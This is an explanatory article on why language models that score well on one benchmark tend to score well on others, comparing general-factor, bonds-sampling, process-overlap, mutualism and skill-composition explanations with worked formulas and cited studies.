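# Why language model abilities rise together: explanations of the general capability factor

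## The pattern to be explained

The general capability factor is a statistical summary of how language models differ from one another. When researchers give many models the same tests, in subjects as different as law, algebra and programming, the models that do well on one test mostly do well on the rest. The pattern is strong enough that a single number per model can summarize much of the table of scores. Psychologists have known of a similar pattern in people for more than a century and still argue about its cause. For language models, the cause matters in practice because the rival explanations have different implications for whether a developer can add or remove one ability and leave the others roughly unchanged.

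### Models, training and tests

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Today's models are neural networks whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these in stages. During pretraining, the network predicts each next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make those predictions slightly better. The average error of the predictions is called the pretraining loss.

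Training a network to predict internet text does not target specific subjects such as algebra or law. But that text records people arguing, calculating and recalling facts, and Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that a network that gets better at predicting it also gets better at modelling the thinking behind it.

Later training is everything developers do to the model after that. Instruction tuning trains it on examples of requests paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers of the kinds people prefer. Many recent models are also trained at length on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check.

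A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic word problems. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short scene. MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice exam questions across many subjects. The score is usually the percentage of correct answers.

Researchers compare two benchmarks by computing the correlation between their scores across models, which ranges from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means that scores on one benchmark rise in a perfect straight line with scores on the other, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. A rank correlation uses each model's rank instead of its score, which helps when the best models are bunched near the top of a test.

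In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children's marks in apparently unrelated school subjects all correlated positively, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. He proposed that a single underlying ability explained it. The general factor, which grew out of this idea, is the one dimension that best summarises how test-takers differ across a set of tests. A test's loading is how strongly it is related to a factor. A general factor does not prove that a single ability exists. Godfrey Thomson soon showed that many small independent abilities could produce the same correlations.

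### How strong the pattern is

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took their scores from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models and test results. Many of the 3,862 models in the initial sample were slight variations on one another, and counting near-duplicates separately would distort any correlation. They removed near-duplicates with a clustering program, then dropped models whose names were too similar to that of another model of the same size, which left 591 models.

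The twelve tests ranged from arithmetic to medicine and European history. All 66 correlations between them were positive, with a mean of 0.73. Subject matter was a poor guide to which pairs agreed: the lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics test, while specialist knowledge of law and ethics correlated at 0.98 with knowledge of health. (The mathematics sets were short, at 51 and 41 questions, which makes their scores noisier.)

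Ilić and Gignac expected a general factor above four narrower ones, for reasoning, specialist knowledge, reading and mathematics. That model failed, but a model with a general factor alongside one narrower factor, for knowledge and reading combined, fitted acceptably. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance in scores, and its highest loading, 0.96, was on a mixture of statistics, abstract algebra and econometrics questions.

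In people, the average correlation between mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance. Some of the gap between models and people is probably an artefact. Models don't get tired, so they can be given tests of a thousand questions, and longer tests give more reliable scores, which correlate more strongly. Among the six shortest tests, the mean correlation was 0.63, which is lower than across all twelve but still above the human figure. All twelve tests were also verbal, and a battery that included spatial puzzles might have shown weaker correlations.

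Much the same pattern appears with newer models and harder tests. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, using scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the tests itself under uniform conditions. They found one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. Loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science. If tests are correlated only through this one factor, the expected correlation between any two is the product of their loadings. For GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, a programming test with a loading of 0.93, the expected correlation is 0.87, so the two tests should rank models in nearly the same order.

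In the same paper, Haznitrama and colleagues also report a counterexample. They gave ten models visual puzzles in which the solver must find the missing picture in a grid, and scores on these correlated at only 0.09 with the average on standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the positive manifold describes the tests that people usually run and may not hold for others.

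The most recent measurement, *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), uses a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, so it is better read as an update than as independent confirmation. It covers 96 configurations, each one model at one setting of reasoning effort, with complete scores on twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or long tasks with software tools. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79.

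Epoch AI, a research institute that collects benchmark results, sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other to test whether benchmarks of the same kind rank models more similarly than benchmarks of different kinds. (Its write-up gives the number of benchmarks as both 15 and 17.) The median rank correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories, so benchmarks in the same category agree somewhat more, but not much more. Some of these correlations are based on as few as five models, and a few exceptional models could change them considerably.

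Epoch AI also points out a problem with all of these studies. If a benchmark's results include both a 2019 model and a 2025 one, the two will rank in the same order on nearly any other test. Zhu tried to correct for this by removing the part of each benchmark's scores that release date predicts, then repeating the factor analysis. The first factor's share of the variance that the tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty is wide enough that there may have been no fall. Kearns made a similar correction for model size, and the mean correlation dropped from 0.64 to 0.48, according to Zhu's summary. Part of the pattern is therefore that newer and larger models are better at almost everything, but it is not obvious why a larger model should improve at law and algebra together.

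### Where the percentages come from

A figure like 75% sounds like a discovery over and above the correlations. Mostly it is the correlations again.

Take K tests and suppose that every pair correlates at the same value r. Rescale each test so that its variance across models is 1, which makes the total variance K. Now look for the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This is the first principal component, and its variance is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation table. Because all the tests are alike, the weights must be equal. Each row of the table holds a single 1 (the test with itself) and K − 1 copies of r, so the eigenvalue is

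1 + (K − 1)r.

With K = 10 and r = 0.73, the first component accounts for 1 + 9 × 0.73 = 7.57 of the total variance of 10, or about 76%. The other nine components account for 0.27 each, or 2.7%.

Dividing the formula by K gives the first component's share of the variance as r + (1 − r)/K, which is close to r when there are many tests. The share can look large even when the tests are only weakly correlated. Ten tests that correlate at 0.3 give a share of 37%, and ten uncorrelated tests give 10%.

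Real correlations are not all equal, but the formula is still a good approximation. For Zhu's twelve benchmarks, which have a mean correlation of 0.79, it predicts a first eigenvalue of about 9.7. The observed value was 9.53, or 79.4% of the variance. For Ilić and Gignac's data, the formula gives 75%, but they report 66% because they used factor analysis. A principal component includes some of the variance specific to each test. Factor analysis excludes that variance, and their model also attributed some of the remaining shared variance to the knowledge and reading factor. Percentages from different methods are therefore not directly comparable.

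### One factor, three or eight

Other researchers have found several abilities in similar tables. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks. The correlations were largely positive, with a mean of 0.56, and three factors described them best: comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling in the narrow sense of predicting text (31%) and reasoning (17%). Models with instruction tuning tended to score higher on the reasoning factor and lower on the language modelling one, which is some evidence that the factors can vary separately. The statistical fit was poor, as expected with barely more models than tasks. The three factors were also positively correlated with each other, at 0.22 to 0.51, so there could be a weaker general factor behind all three.

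*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) identified eight factors from 60 models and 44 tasks, including general language understanding, long-document comprehension, specialist question answering and graduate-level reasoning. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues kept factors with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning that each explained more variance than a single test has by itself, and aimed to explain 85% of the total variance. With 44 tasks, a small cluster of similar ones can produce a factor with an eigenvalue above 1. Parallel analysis is stricter because it keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than would be expected from random data. Zhu kept just one factor under this rule, as did Haznitrama and colleagues.

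The second choice was to assume that the eight factors are uncorrelated. A general factor then can't appear as a separate factor. Its variance is divided among the eight, and a task that depends on it loads on several of them at once. This assumption is legitimate because the same correlations fit many sets of axes, just as you can describe a position on a map by north and east or by two diagonals. But it means that eight uncorrelated factors are no evidence against a general one.

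Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used the answers of more than 4,000 models to individual questions from six benchmarks to compare six possible structures, including a single general factor and six unrelated factors. They chose a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark as the best balance of fit, prediction and simplicity. The general factor rose reliably with model size, but most of the benchmark-specific factors hardly did, and the one for following instructions depended mainly on later training. Many of the models are adapted, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, so the sample is effectively much smaller than 4,000.

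The disagreement about numbers is therefore milder than it seems. A theory has to explain a dominant common dimension and leave room for narrower abilities that vary somewhat independently.

### Two sources of correlation

A little algebra helps to keep the explanations apart. Let b be the list of a model's component skills, where a component skill is any smaller ability or piece of knowledge that a task draws on. Let x be the list of its benchmark scores. A table A records how heavily each benchmark uses each skill, with a zero wherever a benchmark doesn't use one. Then

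x = Ab + noise.

Now consider many models. Their skills vary, and Σ is the table of how those skills vary together: a positive entry means that models with more of one skill tend to have more of another. The covariances between benchmark scores (correlations before rescaling) follow from the two tables:

Cov(x) = AΣAᵀ + noise,

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. Factor analysts use the same equation with a handful of factors in place of the skills.

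Benchmark scores can correlate for either of two reasons. The first is shared components, meaning that different tasks use the same skills. Suppose three skills are uncorrelated across models and each has a variance of 1. One test's score is the sum of skills 1 and 2, and another's is the sum of skills 2 and 3. Each score then has a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1 because both include skill 2, so their correlation is 0.5.

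The second, joint acquisition, is correlation in Σ. Models that have one component skill also tend to have others, even if no two tasks use the same skill. Suppose the first test uses skills 1 and 2 and the second uses skills 3 and 4. If every pair of skills correlates at one third across models, the tests again correlate at 0.5.

If models tend even weakly to acquire skills together, their scores on broad tests can correlate strongly. If each test draws equally on n skills of its own, and any two skills correlate at s, the tests correlate at ns/(1 + (n − 1)s). With fifty skills per test and a correlation of just 0.05 between skills, the result is 0.72, about what Ilić and Gignac measured. The correlation is this high because averaging over fifty skills cancels most of the variation specific to each skill but keeps the variation they share.

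Benchmark scores alone can't distinguish the two cases because, as in the map problem, any change of axes in the list of skills can be matched by a change in A that leaves every predicted score the same. Evidence about A has to come from elsewhere, such as looking inside a network to see whether two tasks use the same parts. The equation also assumes that skills add up, so that strength in one makes up for weakness in another. This isn't true of many tasks. For example, a model that can't read an algebra question will get it wrong even if it is good at algebra.

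All of these correlations are across the different models that developers happened to build. Krakauer (2026) adds in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that these models are not independent draws, since developers design each one to improve on earlier ones. The correlations do not by themselves show how training one model on one skill affects its other skills. Similarly, height correlates with vocabulary across children aged five to fifteen, but teaching a child new words does not make the child taller.

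In the notation above, training changes a model's skills by some amount Δb, and its scores change by

Δx = AΔb.

Σ no longer appears, so if training changes only one skill, scores will change only on the benchmarks that use that skill, however strongly the benchmarks correlate across models. Training on one skill can therefore affect many benchmarks under shared components, but it need not under joint acquisition unless it also alters other skills inside the same network. Whether it does depends on how networks learn. Testing this requires training one copy of a model on the skill and comparing it, on the full set of tests, with a matched copy that did not get that training.

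## The view that tests share many small skills

In Spearman's theory, a pupil's mark in English is the sum of a general ability that every subject draws on, an ability specific to English, and some noise. The specific abilities are unrelated to one another, so marks in English and mathematics can correlate only because both depend on the general ability.

He had a way to check this. If the general ability is the only link, every correlation is the product of two loadings, so for any four tests

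r₁₃ × r₂₄ = r₁₄ × r₂₃,

because each side is the product of all four loadings. With loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, for instance, the left side is 0.63 × 0.48 and the right side is 0.54 × 0.56, and both come to 0.302. In Spearman's data the two sides agreed closely, which gave him a lot of confidence in the theory.

Godfrey Thomson replied to Spearman in 1916 with a simulation, which the statistician Cosma Shalizi describes in his lecture notes, *The Truth about Principal Components and Factor Analysis* (2009). Thomson drew cards to decide which of many small abilities each imaginary test would use, and rolled 5,220 dice to supply the scores. The simulation included no general ability, yet the results still fitted Spearman's equation.

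Thomson called the small abilities bonds but never specified what they were. In a reassessment of the dispute, Tredoux (2025) notes that inherited traits, facts, practised skills and habits of thought could all count. This vagueness annoyed later psychologists, but it makes the idea easy to apply to language models, where a bond can be any component skill, such as knowing a date, applying a rule of grammar or doing a step in long division. The bonds model also assumes that bonds are very numerous, that each test uses a sample of them, and that they are independent, so a test-taker who has one is no more likely to have another.

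### How independent bonds imitate one ability

Suppose that every bond has a variance of 1 across test-takers, and that a test score is simply the sum of the bonds the test uses. A test that uses n_i bonds then has a variance of n_i. The covariance of two tests is n_ij, the number of bonds they share, because a bond adds to the covariance only if it appears in both sums. So

r_ij = n_ij / √(n_i n_j).

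If one test draws on 400 bonds, another draws on 100, and they share 80, their correlation is 80/200, or 0.4. Even if the larger test drew on all 100 of the smaller test's bonds, the correlation would be only 0.5.

Now let chance decide which bonds a test uses. There are N bonds in the pool, and test i uses each of them with probability p_i, regardless of what the other tests use. On average it uses p_i N bonds and shares p_i p_j N of them with test j. Putting these into the formula gives

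r_ij ≈ p_i p_j N / √(p_i N × p_j N) = √p_i × √p_j.

This is Spearman's product of loadings, with √p_i as the loading. A factor analyst who didn't know about the bonds would report one general factor, and a test's loading on it would reflect only how much of the pool the test uses.

The match is very close but not exact, because the actual overlap between two tests varies by chance. If two tests each use half of a pool of 500 bonds, chance moves their correlation by about 0.02 around the expected 0.5, which is about the same size as the sampling error of a correlation measured on 1,000 people. Shalizi's notes include a check with 50 test-takers, eleven tests and 500 bonds. Over 200 repeats, the standard statistical test for a single factor rejected it about as often as it would have if there really had been one.

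In an earlier essay, *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), Shalizi ran a larger simulation that is now the best-known illustration of the point (g is psychologists' name for the general factor). The simulation used eleven tests, as in a widely used IQ battery. Each test drew on between 1 and 500 abilities from a shared pool of 500, plus up to 500 more that no other test used, for a total of 2,766 abilities. All the abilities were independent of one another, and only three were used in all eleven tests.

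Shalizi then simulated 1,000 people and added up their scores. One factor accounted for 47.8% of the variance, with loadings from 0.42 to 0.96, and a goodness-of-fit test did not reject the one-factor model (p = 0.71).

Nearly all of this follows from the formula. If a test uses s abilities from the shared pool and t in total, its loading should be s/√(500t). The first test used 478 shared abilities and 506 in total, which gives a loading of 0.950, and the simulation gave 0.955. Averaging the squared loadings over all eleven tests predicts that the factor will account for 47.7% of the variance. That share is well above average, however. When Shalizi repeated the simulation a thousand times with new random assignments, the average was 29%.

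Shalizi did not offer this as a serious picture of the mind, and pointed out its main defect: its results fit a single factor too closely, whereas real IQ batteries fail the test for a single factor because they also contain narrower ones. Using several pools of bonds, each producing its own factor, would fix this. The explanation would need the same change to apply to language models, since Hardy and colleagues found that a general factor plus separate factors for each benchmark described the answers best.

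Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, concluded that the two models cannot be distinguished statistically. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, showed how to fit the bonds model to real scores. They stressed that the two models fit equally well but imply very different things about how a brain works.

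It may still be possible to tell one general factor from many bonds by looking at the geometry of the scores and not just their correlations, as Shalizi suggests in an online notebook, *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010). If only one factor affected the scores, then without noise every test-taker's scores would lie on a single straight line. With thousands of bonds, they would not have to. Language models seem well suited to this check because they can take very long tests, which average out the noise. But Spearman also allowed each test its own specific ability, and those abilities would move the scores off the line too, so the check works only if they are negligible.

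### How much overlap language models would need

When every test uses the same fraction p of the pool, the formula reduces to r = p. The mean correlation of 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac measured would require each of their tests to use about 73% of the bonds. Any two tests would share 0.73², or about 53%, of the pool.

That is a lot of overlap for arithmetic and European history. Correcting for model size helps only partly: at the corrected mean of 0.48 that Kearns obtained, each test would still use nearly half of the pool. With unequal fractions, p is the square of a test's loading, and the loadings that Haznitrama and colleagues report give 88% for GPQA Diamond and 86% for LiveCodeBench. The lowest figure, 59%, belongs to Humanity's Last Exam, which is strange if harder and more varied questions should call on more skills. (Very hard tests bunch weak models near zero, and this may have lowered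 the loading.)

The figures are less absurd than they look, because a bond affects them only if models differ in it. Every model on a modern leaderboard can parse a simple English sentence, so that skill barely varies across models and adds almost nothing to any correlation. The 73% refers only to skills that differ between models.

The view has more difficulty explaining the correlations between individual pairs of tests. Ilić and Gignac's law and health tests correlate at 0.98, so under the formula they would have to use almost the same bonds. The two sets of elementary mathematics questions would overlap far less, because they correlate at only 0.35. Even allowing for noise in the short mathematics sets, this is the opposite of what we would expect if the correlations came from shared skills.

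Krakauer reports an even lower correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Random sampling can't produce that if both tests also correlate well with others. For √(p₁p₂) to be 0.04, at least one of the two tests must use 4% of the pool or less, and a test that small could not correlate above 0.2 with anything. This pair is weak evidence, though, because Krakauer's minimum was five models per pair, and with five models a measured 0.04 is compatible with a true correlation of almost 0.9.

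Tests can also correlate at 0.73 with much less overlap if some bonds count more than others. If every test uses the same ten bonds and a hundred of its own, and each of the ten carries 5.2 times the weight of an ordinary bond, the common part of a test's variance is 10 × 5.2², or 270, out of 370. The tests then correlate at 0.73 though they share only 9% of their bonds. The ten could plausibly be skills like understanding what a question asks, following instructions and keeping track of a long calculation. But a small set of heavily weighted skills used by every test comes close to being the general ability that Thomson wanted to do without.

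Joint acquisition is cheaper. If two tests share a fraction f of their n bonds, the earlier formula for skills acquired together, in which any two different skills correlate at s, becomes

r = [f + (n − f)s] / [1 + (n − 1)s].

Suppose two tests each draw on 50 bonds and share a fifth of them. If the bonds are independent, the tests correlate at 0.2, but if the bonds correlate with each other at just 0.04, the correlation between the tests rises to 0.74. The second case drops the assumption that bonds are independent, and that assumption was what made Thomson's model a rival to Spearman's.

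### Are the bonds independent?

An old objection to Thomson's theory suggests that language models violate this assumption badly. Tredoux recounts Spearman's 1927 argument that the theory leaves no room for differences between individuals. If everyone's score is the sum of a great many small, independent parts, the highs and lows cancel and everyone ends up near the average.

Correlations hide this problem because they ignore the scale of the scores. Suppose each model has each bond independently with a probability of one half, and its score is the percentage of the test's bonds that it has. For a test of n bonds, the standard deviation across models is 50/√n percentage points, or about 1.6 points for a thousand bonds. But benchmark scores usually spread over tens of points across a large collection of models. A standard deviation of 15 points would require a test to use only about eleven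 bonds, far fewer than Thomson's idea of innumerable small causes suggests. The calculation assumes that scores rise in step with the number of bonds. Questions that require many bonds at once could magnify small differences, but probably not enough to turn a 1.6-point spread into the one seen on leaderboards.

Thomson answered that people might differ in the number or quality of their bonds, and Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary agree that the model never required everybody to have the same number. Language models surely do differ in this way, since a larger model trained on more text learns more of everything. But the bonds are then no longer independent. If some models have more bonds than others throughout the pool, a model that has one bond is more likely to have any other, and the overall share of bonds a model has is a single number that affects every test. Pure sampling from independent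 bonds is therefore a poor account of language models. The weaker claim that shared component skills produce some of the correlation, in addition to whatever joint acquisition produces, is still tenable.

### Bottlenecks

Thomson's model also assumes that skills add together. Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway dropped this assumption in their 2016 process overlap theory. They distinguish processes that belong to one domain, such as verbal or spatial ones, from general executive processes that control attention. Executive processes include keeping a goal in mind, ignoring distractions and updating what you remember. Tests in every domain use some executive processes, but no single process is used in every question.

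The formal model appears in Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. In their simulations, the probability of a correct answer is

P = σ(θ_g − b_g) × σ(θ_s − b_s), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ_g adds up the person's executive processes that the question uses, θ_s does the same for the specific processes, and the two b's are the question's difficulty on each count. Strengths can offset weaknesses within each sum but not between the two, because the probabilities multiply. Someone who matches the difficulty on both counts has a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 probability of answering correctly. Someone two units above on the specific side and two units below on the executive side has the same total ability, but a probability of only 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.10, because the weak executive processes cap it at 0.12.

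To show that this yields a general factor, Conway and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, each with 200 uncorrelated processes: 50 executive, and 50 each for verbal, spatial and fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems). Each of nine tests drew on a sample of these processes. A model with three narrower factors and a general factor above them fitted well in all 200 runs. Fluid reasoning loaded most strongly on the general factor because its questions used the most executive processes. So the theory produces the layered structure that Thomson's single pool can't. Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude that an IQ score is an index of many specific abilities, much as a price index summarises many prices without causing them.

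Deary, Cox and Ritchie (2016) criticize this explanation in *Getting Spearman off the Skyhook*. Psychologists measure executive processes with much the same kinds of tests that yield g, so they argue that explaining g by those processes may just redescribe it. They also find it unclear how a set of bottlenecks differs from one basic mechanism, which they compare to a cassette player that limits the sound of every tape, however good the recording.

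Process overlap theory is about people, so applying it to trained networks is an analogy. The most natural counterpart would be a function that many tasks depend on and whose failure can make an answer wrong, such as finding the relevant sentence in a long prompt, holding an intermediate result, or following the required answer format. If the analogy holds, improving one of these functions should raise scores on many benchmarks at once, but mainly for models that already have the specific knowledge, and teaching chemistry to a model that keeps misreading the questions should help little.

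### Skills that help each other grow

A different theory does without overlap altogether. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, borrowed an equation that ecologists use for species that benefit one another. In their theory, called mutualism, abilities start out unrelated, and each one makes the others easier to develop. Better short-term memory helps a child find better strategies, for example, and better strategies make memory more efficient. If x_i is the level of ability i, it changes over time according to

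dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ_j M_ij x_j x_i / K_i,

where the sum runs over all the other abilities. The first part is ordinary growth that slows as x_i approaches a limit K_i, at a speed set by a_i. The second part is the help, and M_ij is the strength of the help that ability j gives to ability i.

Growth stops when x_i = K_i + Σ_j M_ij x_j, so each ability ends above its own limit, K_i, by an amount that depends on all the other abilities. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with sixteen abilities, independent limits and every M_ij set to 0.05. With those values, the final level of each ability is proportional to its own limit plus 0.2 times the sum of all sixteen limits. That shared sum makes any two abilities correlate at 0.51, which matches the simulated correlations of close to 0.5. A single factor fitted the simulation results well.

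The outcome is very sensitive to M, the strength of the help. By the same algebra, raising M from 0.05 to 0.056 lifts the correlation to 0.73, and at 0.067 growth never stops. Van der Maas and colleagues got a more realistic structure by making the links stronger within four groups of abilities than between groups. This produced four correlated factors with a general factor above them.

The evidence from people is weak. Since abilities need time to influence each other, the general factor should get stronger as children grow up. Gignac's *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested this in 5,200 people aged 2½ to 90. The factor strengthened slightly up to about age ten, but most or all of the increase seemed to come from differences in how many subtests each age group took.

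Applying mutualism to networks is also an extrapolation. It would mean that learning one skill during training makes another easier to learn, perhaps because practice on computer code builds mechanisms that also help the network follow a logical argument. This would be a kind of joint acquisition with a cause inside the network, so changing one skill would change others even if no benchmark used both. In the sixteen-ability example, raising one ability's limit raises each of the other abilities by a sixth as much as it raises that ability. Researchers could also repeat Gignac's test on models by checking whether skills become more correlated during training.

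### The defence of a real general factor

Shalizi argues in his essay that intelligence tests correlate because psychologists design them to. The blogger Dalliard disputes this in a long reply, *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, citing test batteries whose makers did not want to measure g. One battery of 29 subtests was based on the idea that g is a statistical artefact, yet all its subtests correlated positively. A later analysis found a general factor that accounted for 59% of the variance the subtests had in common.

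In another study, people took 42 tests from three separate batteries. All 861 correlations were positive, and the general factors of the three batteries were statistically indistinguishable. Dalliard thinks this refutes sampling, because batteries with different tests should sample different abilities and so produce different general factors. But if all the tests draw on one pool, the formula √p_i × √p_j holds for any two of them, even from different batteries, so Thomson's model also predicts a single factor for all three. The result does count against the idea that each battery draws on its own pool.

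The psychologist Arthur Jensen's objections, which Dalliard quotes at length, are harder to answer. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards must have a lot in common, yet scores on these two tasks correlate less with each other than scores on vocabulary and on arranging patterned blocks do. Brain damage can also destroy one ability and leave another intact, even though the two correlate strongly in the population. If shared bonds caused the correlation, damage to one ability should hurt the other.

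Jensen compares correlated abilities to two electric motors that run off one battery. Both slow down as the battery drains, but breaking one doesn't affect the other. This is the same explanation as joint acquisition, and for language models the battery corresponds to the computation and data used in training. Testing whether damage to one ability affects another is also much easier in a network than in a person, since researchers can switch off chosen parts and see which tasks the network does worse on.

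Tredoux objects on different grounds, arguing that the bonds model was never a real alternative to g. A bond that can contribute to any test is already a small piece of general ability, so a pool of bonds is just g divided into parts, "a gaggle of little gs". The final formula depends only on the fractions p_i, which Thomson simply assumed. Chance, which he thought explained everything, averages out. Tredoux also doubts that bonds could be independent in any working mind, because hard problems have steps that depend on earlier ones and something has to coordinate them.

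Cyril Burt, another psychologist of the period, had made the first of these points in 1940, remarking that a bushel of wheat is still a bushel even if you insist on calling it innumerable grains. Thomson granted in his 1947 obituary of Spearman that there was probably a general factor of intelligence, but he dropped this and similar concessions from the last edition of his textbook in 1951. Deary, Cox and Ritchie judged in 2016 that nobody could yet choose between Thomson's theory and Spearman's on statistical or biological grounds.

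Burt and Tredoux are right if all you have is correlations, but their argument is weaker if you can intervene, because you can remove some of the small skills and leave the rest.

### What training should do

Suppose that training raises every bond used by test i by the same small amount δ. The score on test i goes up by n_i δ, and the score on test j by n_ij δ, since only the shared bonds count. Divide each gain by the standard deviation of its test, √n_i or √n_j, and the ratio of the second gain to the first is

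n_ij / √(n_i n_j) = r_ij.

If independent shared bonds were the whole explanation, transfer would equal the correlation. Training that raised the score on one benchmark by a standard deviation would raise the score on another by 0.73 of a standard deviation, without any training on the second. If abilities were acquired together but did not share bonds or help each other, the second score would not improve.

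Studies of people mostly find that training improves only the abilities trained. Dalliard cites a review in which working memory training temporarily improved the trained abilities but not more distant ones, and another in which practice raised scores least on the tests with the highest loadings on the general factor. These findings are a problem for the view that tests share many skills, although practice may mostly teach things that are specific to one test, such as its format.

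The effect of training then depends on which bonds it changes. Improving a bond that many tests use should raise scores on all of them, and removing it should lower them all. A developer can isolate a skill only to the extent that no other test uses its bonds, and the strength of the correlations between tests doesn't by itself determine how many such bonds there are. Suppose twelve tests each use a random 73% of one pool of bonds, so that every correlation is 0.73. The chance that none of the other eleven tests uses a given bond is less than one in a million, which makes isolating a whole skill practically impossible. Suppose instead that 73% of each test's bonds form a core common to all twelve, and the remaining 27% belong to that test alone. Every correlation is still 0.73, but a developer could train or delete over a quarter of the bonds behind one test without affecting the others.

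## The view that complex abilities combine the same basic skills

Thomson's model adds small abilities together, but many tasks need several of them at once. A word problem about a loan requires reading, choosing the right formula and doing arithmetic, and a mistake at any step usually makes the answer wrong. Solving a task by combining several simpler skills is called skill composition. If many complex abilities depend on the same basic skills, a model with better basic skills should be better at nearly everything.

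Arora and Goyal (2023) worked this idea out mathematically in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*. They start from the measured relationship between a model's size and its prediction error, and prove what it implies about skills if text has a certain structure. They do not try to explain how a network learns.

### Texts, skills and questions

A diagram of this view has every skill on the left and a vast number of short texts on the right. A line connects each text to every skill a reader needs to understand it. One example is a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To see that "they" means the councilmen, a reader needs to know how pronouns work, what "because" implies, and something about councils and demonstrations.

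Each text needs k skills, and Arora and Goyal assume that chance picks them. Some skills can be much commoner than others, but knowing that a text needs one skill gives no hint about which others it needs. (In the quantization model, a rival theory, each piece of text depends on a single unit of knowledge.)

Competence is measured with hypothetical multiple-choice questions added to the texts at test time, such as "Who feared violence?" A model's competence at a skill is its success rate on the questions in a random text that needs the skill. Its competence at a combination of skills is its success rate on the questions in a random text that needs all of them. A wrong answer counts against every skill the text needs, even if only one was at fault. This makes models look worse than they are, but it avoids the need to define a skill or specify what combining skills involves.

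### From prediction error to skills

Part of a model's pretraining loss is unavoidable, because even a perfect reader can't know which word a writer will choose next. The rest is excess error. If a model gives equal odds to "they" referring to the councilmen or the demonstrators, its loss on that question is log 2, and all of it is excess because a human reader has no doubt about the answer.

The theory takes its scaling law from DeepMind's Chinchilla models, whose loss followed the formula

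L = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.61 is the unavoidable part. If N and D both grow tenfold, the second term shrinks by a factor of 10^0.34, or 2.2, and the third by 10^0.28, or 1.9, so the excess roughly halves. For a model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.05, of which 0.44 is excess. Ten times more of both gives 1.83, of which 0.22 is excess. The total loss has fallen by only 11%, but the model is making half as many avoidable errors.

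Arora and Goyal then assume that wrong answers to the added questions track the excess error. This assumption doesn't specify which texts the model gets wrong. A model that fails on 10% of texts might fail on every text that involves irony and on no others.

Random mixing rules this out for most skills. To do badly at a fifth of all skills and spare the rest, a model would have to fail mainly on texts whose skills nearly all come from that fifth, and such texts are rare if chance picks the skills. Let θ be the share of texts on which the model makes a mistake. The theorem guarantees that at least a fraction 1 − α of skills have an error rate of βθ or less, provided that

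kθ [q log β + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − α))] > H(θ),

where q = αβ and H(θ) = −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ). The right side reflects how many ways there are to choose the failed texts. The left side reflects how unlikely it is that any one choice hits the same skills so hard.

Suppose the model fails on 10% of texts and each text needs eight skills. By the formula, at least 80% of skills then have an error rate of 31% or less. With sixteen skills per text, the limit falls to 24%. Arora and Goyal conclude that, at the same level of loss, a model should learn skills better from text that requires more of them. For example, it might learn them better from a college textbook than from a children's book. They knew of no study that had checked this.

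### Combinations the model never saw

The result about combinations comes from joining texts in pairs. Suppose the excess error halves, so that the model fails on half as many texts as before. A pair contains a mistake if either text does, so the share of pairs with a mistake is at most twice the new share for single texts, which equals the old share. Each pair of texts needs 2k skills, which you can count as k random pairs of skills. The diagram has the same form as before, with pairs of skills in place of single ones, so the theorem gives pairs the same limit that single skills had before the error halved.

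If excess error falls by a factor of m, the theorem guarantees the same competence on combinations of m skills as it previously guaranteed on single skills. A tenfold increase in parameters and data halves this error, so each such increase doubles the number of skills a model can combine at a given level of competence. Real models could do better, because the theorem only sets a minimum.

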